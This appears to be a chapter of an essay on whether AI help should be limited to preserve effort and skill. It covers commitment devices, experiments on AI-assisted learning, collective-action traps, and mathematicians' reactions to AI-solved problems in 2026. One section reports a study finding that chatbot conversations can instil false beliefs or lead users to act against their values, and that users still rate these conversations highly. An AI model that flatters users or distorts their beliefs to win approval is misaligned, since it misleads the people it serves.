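Someone who expects to abandon a plan and regret it can give up the freedom to change his mind in advance, while the plan still looks good to him. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people want to do this. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a bank in the Philippines, then offered 710 of them, picked at random, an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. Of those, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely than other women to accept. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group.

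In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a harsher contract. Smokers paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine and got the money back only if they passed. Otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 per cent signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and the difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only those who signed, it made about 27 per cent of them quit. But 66 per cent of the signers failed, according to the research network J-PAL, which adds that frequent visits from deposit collectors may explain some of the success. Giné and colleagues disclose that two of them have ties to a company that offers such contracts online.

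Both experiments support leaving the decision with the individual, since some people chose to restrain themselves. But most people refused to, and a paternalist could argue that those who most needed the restraint were among them.

Some people who refused the device may have had no use for it, because they had little present bias or did not want to quit. Others may have worried about needing the money for a doctor. Someone who wrongly believes he has little present bias will also refuse, since he expects to keep to his plan without help. And a person may know his weakness but doubt that the device is strong enough.

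An experiment with 913 low-income people in the Philippines gives some support to this last explanation. In *When Commitment Fails*, the economist Anett John describes a savings account that required regular instalments and let customers choose their own penalty for missing them. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that 27 per cent of those offered this account took it, while 42 per cent took a different one that only restricted withdrawals. Of the people who took the instalment account, 55 per cent defaulted and lost money. Those who best understood their own present bias were less likely to sign up, and also less likely to default. John suspects that many of the others only partly understood their bias and chose penalties too small to keep them saving.

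The cellist could make the same mistake. Suppose he thinks his beta is 0.55 when it is really 0.5, and he agrees to pay 1.5 next month if he skips the exercise. He expects practising to feel like −0.5 on the day and skipping like −0.825, so he trusts himself to practise. Instead, practising feels like −1 and skipping like −0.75, so he skips and loses the 1.5 as well as the 10. He would have practised if the penalty had been more than 2.

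An AI that had watched him break several such promises could tell him so, which might be the most useful thing it could do for him. Imposing the penalty on people who had declined it would be much harder to justify. Nobody can tell from a refusal alone whether a person is misjudging himself or just wants the help, and a compulsory scheme would bind both kinds of people.

### What AI help does to unaided work

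In the example, the cellist loses a skill by accepting help. Several experiments have tested a similar assumption by giving people AI help and then taking it away.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised it, then took an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only their books, some with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and some with a guarded version that had been given the solutions and common mistakes and instructed to offer hints without revealing the answer.

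| | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain chatbot** | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| **Guarded tutor** | 127 per cent higher | No significant difference |

Pupils' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found that its errors were probably not the main problem. Pupils seem to have done worse because they used it as a crutch. Current systems make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would make them easier to rely on in this way.

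The guarded tutor is evidence for letting someone other than the learner decide how much help to allow. Its limit was also a fixed rule, which teachers helped to write and pupils could not switch off. But these pupils were schoolchildren, whom even Mill would not leave to decide for themselves. The rule also only prevented the damage, since pupils who used the tutor did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook.

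Adults can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, they averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because the unassisted programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them.

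Among the programmers who had an AI, the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, almost as much as the people without one. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. The programmers chose how to use the AI, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. This weakens the argument a defender of individual choice will draw from these scores, that adults can use an AI without losing the skill.

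AI help may also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people did twelve fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5. The AI group then lost access without warning, and everyone did three more problems. Those who had lost the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so skipping suggests that people did not want to try.

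This comparison was not quite fair, because the experiment excluded anyone who failed the early problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass them. When Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment, the gap in solving shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65 per cent, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. If help today does make effort feel harder tomorrow, the cellist's problem gets worse each time he gives in. If the effort of the exercise rose from 6 to 8, he would still plan to do it, but he would now need a penalty of more than 6 to keep him to the plan.

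Other studies, however, have found that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. From the chat logs, Contractor and Reyes classed 61 per cent of the AI users as working with the AI, 9 per cent as having it do the work, and most of the others as doing both. The gains faded for those who had it do the work.

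*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) likewise found no harm once the AI was gone, and less educated participants still had a modest gain, though they were tested immediately after the task. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program. The average effect was slightly positive (0.14 standard deviations), but the uncertainty ranged from −0.18 to 0.47, so AI help could have done moderate good or some harm.

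The time students spent working may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found that students with and without AI spent equally long on the work, and the AI users moved some of that time from writing to reading. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI spent 11.4 minutes on one of the tasks, while students with it spent 5.9. The assisted students got better marks for their code, but afterwards only 48 per cent of them could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 85 per cent of the others. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports less study time and less knowledge across millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. Present bias leads people to overvalue immediate rewards such as finishing early. But finishing early can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish pupils practised in timetabled sessions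 and still learned less.

None of these studies asked people whether they regretted the help. The pupils in Turkey could hardly have regretted it, since those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. A low score without AI matters only to someone who will have to manage without AI or who cares about being able to. In Bostrom's solved world, nobody will have to, so the cellist's 10 would have to come entirely from the value he places on playing well by himself. Someone who places no value on that loses nothing by accepting help.

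### Conversations that people liked

People do sometimes express regret in conversations with chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of forming a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe risk, at about 8 per cent.

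Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written for them, and regretted it almost at once. They wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The cellist felt similar regret the evening after he took the help, but these users had given up a say in their own quarrels and courtships.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users had visibly acted against their own values. This is unsurprising, since the classifier used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. But users who had taken on false beliefs also gave higher ratings than average, and most kept those beliefs.

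An AI that treated people's approval in the moment as a sign of what they want on reflection would therefore err in a predictable direction. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the AI to decide, because ratings given in the moment are cheap and plentiful, and companies have long used them in training. However, Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to somebody, in which case users might still endorse the arrangement after thinking it over.

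### Whether the later self has authority

The cellist favours doing the exercise both a week before and a month after, and objects only when it is time to play. This is a good reason to side with the plan. Regret alone would be a weaker reason, because hindsight is biased. Effort no longer hurts once it is over, so people can easily wish they had done something that was never worth doing. Suppose the effort counted as 12 and the benefit as 10. Skipping the exercise would be right both a week ahead and on the day, but a month later the cellist might still wish he had the benefit, so an AI that tried only to minimise his future regret would overwork him.

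The man with the bow also has a case. He is the one who feels the effort, and the planner may have forgotten how unpleasant it is. If the exercise feels like 11 every time he does it, and he still thinks so when he has finished, then the plan was the mistake.

In other cases a person's values change. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his socialist ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

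The nobleman's wife can't settle the matter by appealing to what he wanted before and after, as the cellist's friends could, because his younger and older selves disagree. The older man isn't having a weak moment. He may have grown selfish, or learned something about land reform. Philosophers who think that all reasons come from desires have trouble with such cases, and Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, explains that they disagree about whether only present desires can be a basic source of reasons. Shemmer thinks Parfit is partly right, and that future reasons sometimes have authority over what a person decides now. Knowing this would be little help to the nobleman's wife or to an AI in her position.

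Elizabeth Harman gives a more specific reason for caution in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). She starts with the ordinary thought that she should work on her paper tonight because she will be glad tomorrow if she does, and will regret it if she goes to the cinema instead. This seems like good reasoning, but the same form of argument fails in other cases. Suppose parents could have their deaf baby's hearing restored. If they refuse, they will come to love the child he becomes, deafness included, and will be glad they refused. Their gladness will be reasonable because it comes from love of an actual person, but it doesn't show that refusing was right.

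A cellist who gets his skill from an implant instead of practice might spend twenty happy years in a quartet that would never have taken him otherwise. He would be right to be glad, because he would love those friends and that music, but he might still have done better to practise. So "you will thank me" is a poor argument for an AI to make, whether it is offering the implant or refusing it.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises doubts about whether people can predict what they will regret. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say it is marvellous, but you can't know what it is like until you are one, and by then you will care about different things. You therefore can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one you prefer. Waking up with a skill you never learned may be like that, and so may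 ten years of daily practice, which a beginner can't imagine either.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that people can rely on what others tell them. She argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood could still choose rationally whether to have a child by relying on the testimony of mothers. An AI could collect more testimony than any friend could, from thousands of people with implants and thousands without. But Harman considers an objection, drawn from her own earlier argument, that parents may judge parenthood by how glad they are that their children exist. Musicians with implants would be just as attached to the lives they ended up with.

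Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) scores each option by a weighted average of the values that a person's past, present and future selves would put on it. Leaving out past selves, suppose the cellist now rates life with the implant at 4 and life with practice at 7. If he took the implant, he would later rate that life at 9. If he practised, he would later rate that life at 8. With equal weights, practice wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The implant wins once the later self has more than three-quarters of the weight. At four-fifths, for example, it wins by 8 to 7.8.

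The method makes the disagreement precise, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and anyone who chose them for the cellist would in effect be choosing his life for him. The method also assumes that the ratings of very different selves fit on one scale. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that values may change because of outside forces or from within, and that philosophers have hardly considered what these changes mean for autonomy. An implant might itself make the cellist like implants, which is a good reason to let him set his own weights and an even stronger reason not to let the implant's supplier set them.

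### Gratitude for hardship

People can also become attached to hardship, so they may be as grateful to someone who imposes effort as to someone who removes it. Social psychologists call one version of this effort justification. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills recruited college women for a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To join, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and some read nothing. All then heard a deliberately dull recording of the group. The women who had taken the most embarrassing test liked the group best. Aronson and Mills proposed that people are uncomfortable thinking they have suffered for something worthless, and relieve the discomfort by deciding that the thing was worth having.

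*The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) used electric shocks instead of the reading, to rule out explanations such as sexual excitement, and again found that people liked the group more after a harsher initiation. Kamau (2012), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the original experiment with seventy people and paid about half of them a reward afterwards. The reward increased their identification with the group, which suggests that the need to justify one's own suffering does not fully explain the effect.

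Outside the laboratory, the evidence is weaker. Lodewijkx and Syroit followed newcomers to two Dutch student organisations through initiations that lasted three to four weeks, one severe and the other mild. Their results were evidence against the idea that a harsher initiation makes a group more attractive. The theory also works best for people who feel they chose the hardship, as the women in 1959 had. Someone whom an AI had refused to help for ten years would not have made that choice, so he would have less need to justify it and might just be angry.

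The effect is still large enough to make people's thanks hard to interpret. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), a system decided when learners could use an AI, and several of them approved. One wrote that failing first "is the whole point of learning". The system may have helped them, or they may have come to like what they had been through. People often speak well of their past whether it was hard, as in military training, or easy, as in a family that did everything for them.

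A partial remedy is to ask how the cellist would feel after each choice. If he would be glad of the implant after taking it and glad of the practice after doing it, his later attitudes give him no reason to prefer either. If he would regret only one, that is some reason to choose the other. People tend to come to accept what has happened to them, so a regret that lasts anyway is better evidence than gratitude, provided they remember what the alternative would have demanded of them. An AI could keep a record of such regrets and show it to the cellist before he chose. It might find, for instance, that most players with implants were content but that those who had already practised for several years often were not. He could then take the implant, or refuse it and ask the AI to hold him to that for a year.

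## Difficulty as a good that no one can keep up alone

Even if the AI holds the cellist to his refusal for a year and he practises every evening, he may not get the life he wanted. He had hoped to play with other learners, for listeners who knew how hard the music was. If everyone else in town has an implant, there are no other learners, and soon there may be no one listening who knows how hard the music is.

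### Why hockey players wanted a rule

Around 1970, most professional ice hockey players wore no helmet, even after a stick injured the brain of Boston's Teddy Green. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a player who told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't." The player added that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that people who watched the team on television knew he had not.

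Some hockey players went without helmets because they were vain or feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets when they have the choice almost always vote for compulsory helmets in secret ballots. Their votes are consistent with their choices because the ballot decides for every player, not just the voter, and a rule for everyone removes most of the worries about wearing one. In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players and let established ones choose.

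Schelling also noticed that a rule can change what an action means. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball batter does not, because his league requires one. Some boys who would never have hired a dinner jacket for a school dance liked having to wear one. Likewise, if nobody were allowed an implant, the cellist would no longer have to explain why he still practised.

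### An orchestra and a school

Two examples with invented figures show why one person's choice may not be enough, and why the remedy differs from case to case.

A hundred amateurs would like to play in an orchestra. Practising takes effort, which counts as −4 for each person who does it. Everyone who practises gets 10 from the concerts, but only if at least 60 people practise, because the orchestra cannot perform with fewer. Anyone who stays out gets 0.

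The same hundred people could also run a music school. Each teacher puts in 4 units of effort and adds 0.1 units to the benefit that each of the hundred residents gets from living among people who can play.

| Others who take part | Orchestra: join | Orchestra: stay out | School: teach | School: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −3.9 | 0 |
| 50 | −4 | 0 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 59 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5.9 |
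| 99 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 9.9 |

The orchestra has two stable states. If everyone practises, each gets 6 and nobody wants to stop. If nobody practises, anyone who started alone would get −4, so nobody starts. The amateurs can remain stuck there even though all of them would prefer the orchestra. To get out, they only need to trust that enough others will join, and nobody has to be forced. If *p* is the chance that at least 59 others practise, practising is worth 10*p* − 4, which is better than staying out once *p* is above 0.4. A sign-up sheet that takes effect only when 60 people have signed would remove the risk of practising when too few others do.

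A sign-up sheet would not keep the school open. If all hundred people teach, each gets 10 − 4 = 6, but any one of them could get 9.9 by stopping. Stopping gains a person 3.9 whatever the others do, so each would still be tempted to stop after promising to teach. If everyone stopped, the school would close and they would all get 0. A penalty above 3.9 for stopping would keep them teaching. They could also each agree to teach only while all the others do, but then one teacher's illness would close the school.

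A smaller group of 41 teachers could keep the school open. Each teacher would get only 0.1, slightly better than having no school, while the 59 people who did nothing would each get 4.1. Schelling calls a group just large enough to gain this way "viable" and notes that its members may well resent the free riders.

Real goods seldom match either example exactly, but they resemble one or the other. An audience that understands a skill is mostly like the orchestra, because people who have struggled with a passage themselves get the most from hearing someone else manage it. Those who make the effort therefore also get much of the benefit. A shared standard of unaided playing works the same way as long as everyone can see who keeps to it. If a player can hide an implant, he gets the credit without the work, and the standard needs enforcement, as in the school example.

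Finding teachers for the next cohort is like running the school, because a town gets its young players whether or not any particular resident taught them. But the town needs only a few cello teachers. Schelling describes a similar case, a committee meeting that isn't worth attending without a quorum and that nobody needs to attend once plenty of others are going. Most residents could be excused from teaching, provided they had a fair way to choose who did it.

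Being needed by other people also resembles the school, except that the person in need is the one who contributes. If a woman with a broken wrist asks her neighbour to cook instead of asking the AI, her dinner comes later and is probably worse, but the neighbour gets to be useful. Everyone in the street might like being needed by their neighbours, yet still ask the AI when they break a wrist themselves.

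Something similar may already be happening in paid work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. A freelancer who gave it up would be slower than his rivals and would not save the market. However, most of these users thought AI would replace other people, so they may not have felt trapped.

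### Students who would pay to lose an app

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used real money to measure a trap of this kind among more than 1,000 American college students. The economists asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while their friends kept theirs. They then asked how much the students would need if other participants at their university were also asked to quit. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participants on their campus to deactivate together.

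| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted if others were asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

Someone who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that students were glad these apps existed. Among users who wished the app they used did not exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. An AI that learned what people want from their separate choices could make the same mistake about implants, since a musician may want one badly only because everyone else has one.

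Any doubts students had about whether everyone would really quit probably did not produce the result. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, explains that the mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of this at about 45 per cent for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely were even keener on the deactivation. Nor did students simply dislike technology, since only 5 per cent wanted to live in a world without map apps.

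The experiment has other limits. Students may fear missing out more than older adults do, and a month without an app is different from a world without it. Students also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid something to be rid of it on their campus, but only 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid to be rid of Instagram. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the idea because they founded a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together. And the students wanted to escape a pastime, not to preserve hard work. The experiment shows that people can be trapped by a product they use willingly, but we can only guess whether implants would be such a product.

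### When walking stops being practical

A product can also change the surroundings until people can hardly do without it. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich calls this a "radical monopoly". If one company controls the sale of soft drinks, a thirsty person can still drink water. But in Los Angeles, Illich argues, motor traffic spread the city out and filled it with roads, so even without a ban on walking, people who would have preferred to walk could no longer get where they needed to go on foot.

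His other example is burial in Mexico, where families used to hold the wake, funeral and dinner themselves and hired only a gravedigger and a priest. The first undertakers had trouble finding customers because people still knew how to bury their dead. Then funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold complete packages, and legislators began to make their services compulsory.

Implants could crowd out practice in a similar way. Composers might write for players who had them, and orchestras might rehearse a new symphony only once because nobody needed more rehearsal. The cellist would still be free to practise, but he would have less and less reason to.

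Illich observes that "many more people are against cars than are against driving them". Each driver thinks one car makes no difference, just as each teacher at the school adds only 0.1. Illich concludes that people can protect themselves only by agreeing politically on what not to produce. He expects them to notice the problem too late, when they can no longer imagine an alternative.

He is too quick to treat every lost ability as a harm. He counts modern medicine among the radical monopolies, though people who gave up home remedies for antibiotics were much better off. He also predicted that feeding the hungry would increase starvation by 1985, but the share of people going hungry fell. He wants protection even for majorities who are happy with what they have, which requires someone to decide that they are mistaken. He does show, however, that people can lose an option without anyone forbidding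 it.

### Purposes that depend on someone else's wishes

Bostrom thinks that some purposes would survive in a solved world because people care who does a thing as well as whether it gets done. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he imagines that A wants B to have what B wants, and B wants A to do something himself. A then has a real reason to do it, and no AI can do it for him. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, even if it is very good. Bostrom also says that people who built robots to perform a tradition's rituals would not have continued the tradition. According to The Independent, he calls such ties "sociocultural entanglement" and gives the example of a gift made by hand to express a feeling for someone.

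These purposes are more secure than a golfer's. A golfer can decide that the ball may as well be carried to the hole, but A can't decide that B no longer wants the speech. Such purposes may also satisfy a stricter idea of meaning in life. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Entirely redundant human effort could not do that. But a speech the couple want from this particular friend has value, and only that friend can produce it.

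Such purposes are weak because they last only as long as other people's wishes do. Greenberg mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him, while some of her own friends would rather talk to an AI. He can't make her want to talk to him. Bostrom suggests that people could give a friend a purpose by coming to want something from that friend, and admits that his simplest example is "a bit hokey". If the cellist's wife came to want to hear him play unaided only to give him a reason to practise, he could reasonably tell her not to bother.

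A gift involves only two people, and a wedding speech involves a few more. Those people can preserve the purpose of each among themselves even if everyone else uses AI for everything, which suggests that people would need fewer general restrictions than Illich thought.

### What a club can keep going

Defenders of individual choice can extend this reply to larger groups. If sixty people want an orchestra of unaided players, they can start one, and nobody else has to give anything up.

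Chess is good evidence that people can't keep up a difficulty alone. The international chess federation forbids players to consult a chess program, called an engine, during a game, and arbiters can search players and their belongings. Players still use engines at home to prepare, so the ban preserves difficulty only where members want it. The main federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move, allows engines, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

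The chess ban works because members give one another what they want, which is a contest between people who accept the same limits. A spectator with an engine on his phone does not spoil it. In a similar case that Schelling describes, shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough members to share the cost, however many other ships use the light. He contrasts this with whaling, where a group that limits its catch gains nothing if enough outsiders keep hunting without limit.

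Sport shows how much enforcement a club may need. *Spirit of sport*, from gymnastics.sport, justifies anti-doping rules on the ground that sport pursues excellence through the "dedicated perfection of each person's natural talents". Some members can secretly ignore this shared standard, so sports bodies test athletes and punish those who break it. Under the current penalties set out in the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, the basic ban for many substances is four years, or two if the athlete can prove that the use was not intentional.

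The rules also apply to recreational athletes, and to coaches and parents who support athletes, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026). They rely partly on governments too. The Australian parliament passed a bill in October 2026 to implement the new version of the code, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards*. A club this large starts to look like a government, since a child who wants to swim seriously has little choice about joining.

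The first Enhanced Games, held in 2026 as a rival to the older sports, encouraged performance-enhancing drugs. *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids* (Murphy, 2026) reports that only one world record was beaten but that athletes were paid life-changing sums. Hunter Armstrong, a swimmer who competed there without drugs, said that eight members of the national team had asked how to enter the next one, according to *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026). The older sports have survived so far. But a rival can draw participants away by paying them even if its contests are no better, and in a solved world it could offer fame.

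### Where clubs fail

Help from an AI can weaken a club without changing its rules. In the orchestra example, people who stayed out got 0. Suppose an AI now gives them music worth 5 to them, with no effort. Joining a successful orchestra is still better, at 6, but a person now has to be more than 90 per cent confident of success for joining to be worthwhile, up from 40 per cent, because 10*p* − 4 is greater than 5 only if *p* is above 0.9.

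A sign-up sheet would still get the orchestra started, but members would have little reason to stay on a bad day. If the effort felt like 5.5 that day instead of 4, a member would get 4.5 from practising and 5 from leaving. Once 41 of the hundred had left, the other 59 could not perform even if they wanted to. The orchestra would also close if the AI's music were worth more than 6 to everyone, but in that case nobody would be worse off.

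It is harder for a club to preserve the experience of being needed. Suppose a retired nurse's neighbours used to come to her with burns and sprains. If an AI can treat these better and immediately, they no longer need her, however many other nurses have promised to keep up their skills. For her to be needed again, her neighbours would have to give up the AI's help. They could agree to come to her first, but everyone would know that better care was immediately available. Some might come because they liked her company, which would give her a purpose of Bostrom's kind, but they would not need her as a nurse.

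Unsolved problems in mathematics are like the whales, because once a company's AI solves one, it is no longer open for anyone.

### From pledges to limits on everyone

People who want something like the orchestra need only a good way to make pledges. An AI could ask them privately and announce the result once sixty had agreed, so that nobody had to go first. It would help people carry out their own choices, and anyone who preferred an implant could have one.

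If members would be tempted to cheat, they can agree in advance to inspections and penalties, as chess players do. This is coercion, but members have consented to it and can leave. Bursztyn and colleagues favour measures of roughly this strength for adults who use social media. They suggest voluntary agreements, redesigning features that make people afraid to stay away, and perhaps moderate taxes. They think broad bans make less sense because many users benefit from the apps.

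Limits on people who never joined are harder to defend. Suppose only 80 of the hundred residents care about the music school, and the other 20 get nothing from it. If only the 80 teach, each of them gets 8 − 4 = 4. If the town makes everyone teach, each of the 80 gets 10 − 4 = 6, but each of the 20 gets −4. The total rises from 320 to 400, so a planner who looked only at totals would compel the 20. The 80 could instead pay the 20 to teach. If each of the 80 gave up 1, that would cover the effort of the 20 and leave each of the 80 with 5. If the 80 were unwilling to pay that much, they would have reason to doubt that the extra teaching was worth forcing on anyone. In a solved world, though, it might be hard to find anything to pay people with.

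A vote on the level of difficulty would count the people in the town who wanted a limit, but it wouldn't measure how much the limit would burden those who didn't. A group's need for discipline also doesn't mean that outsiders should help provide it. Schelling points out that the group may be racketeers enforcing silence or businesses forming a monopoly, and that organizing them is "their problem, not necessarily ours". Cellists who want to ban implants for everyone might be protecting a fine tradition or their own importance, and audiences would bear some of the harm either way.

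The case for a general limit is therefore strongest when outsiders would destroy the good merely by using the shortcut, many people value the good highly, and those bound by the limit lose little. A town that kept AI music out of one concert hall might meet these conditions. A town that made the AI refuse to treat sprains so that the retired nurse had patients would not, because people in pain would be worse off for the sake of her sense of purpose. She might object to this herself.

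## Mathematics in 2026: a community whose problems were solved for it

In 2026, research mathematicians were in a position similar to that of the fictional retired nurse. AI companies solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, without asking them first. Mathematicians have argued ever since about what they lost and who had the right to decide.

### From Leiden to the Riemann hypothesis

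Mathematicians began to organise before the largest results. In September 2025 about sixty mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at Leiden University to discuss machines in mathematical research. A working group of sixteen then spent eight months on a statement, taking comments from other mathematicians. They published it on 2 June 2026 as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed.

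The working group asks individual mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for whatever they publish, and credit the earlier work behind a result. It wants societies and funders to insist on peer review instead of press releases, and to support laboratories independent of industry. It suggests that the field's values may be "worth a delay in obtaining results", but it never asks anyone to leave a problem unsolved. It concedes that mathematicians have a recognised role in universities and public policy but no comparable one in companies' decisions.

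On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, declared that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). When Tao posted the declaration, he regretted that the medallists had not had time to consult people as the Leiden group had (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Even so, more than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

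On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counted 372 results spread over 719 documents, and complained of missing credit and of errors serious enough to require retraction. *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026) found "some tremendous ideas" in the papers but called the writing atrocious. Volunteers soon began rewriting them, and *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited everyone from students to professors to help. OpenAI had used its AI to make the discoveries and left people to tidy them up, so it had in effect decided which difficulties mathematicians would keep.

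In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for 167 years. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the work took about six weeks, and the proof is some 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer confirmed the proof before people had time to understand it. A month earlier, Tao had guessed that humans and AI would solve the problem together around 2050. An Italian mathematician who had worked on the hypothesis independently for almost twelve years rushed to release an unfinished manuscript.

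By the start of December, mathematicians had two declarations, a new association, and an Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study. None of these could stop a company from publishing a proof. In a late November podcast, Tao compared the companies' proofs to "toxic waste" that the companies clean up as little as they can, according to *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026).

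### What an open problem is for

The medallists think open problems have two uses, and they don't claim that mathematics ought to be hard for its own sake. First, people could solve a famous problem only by finding new ideas, so a solution was a sign that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it from a textbook. Second, problems train people, and supervisors often choose students' problems for that reason. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and they fear that companies will go on producing answers faster than anyone can learn from them.

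This argument supports keeping difficulty only where it leads to understanding. An AI that explained its proofs beautifully would address much of the worry about landmarks. Training is harder to replace. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes a student who no longer felt like "putting in any effort at all" because the models could do everything. Ranade's generation couldn't look up answers quickly and had to struggle, which "somehow made us love it". That love may be a reason to let students struggle, or it may reflect the attachment to past hardship that Aronson and Mills found in their discussion groups.

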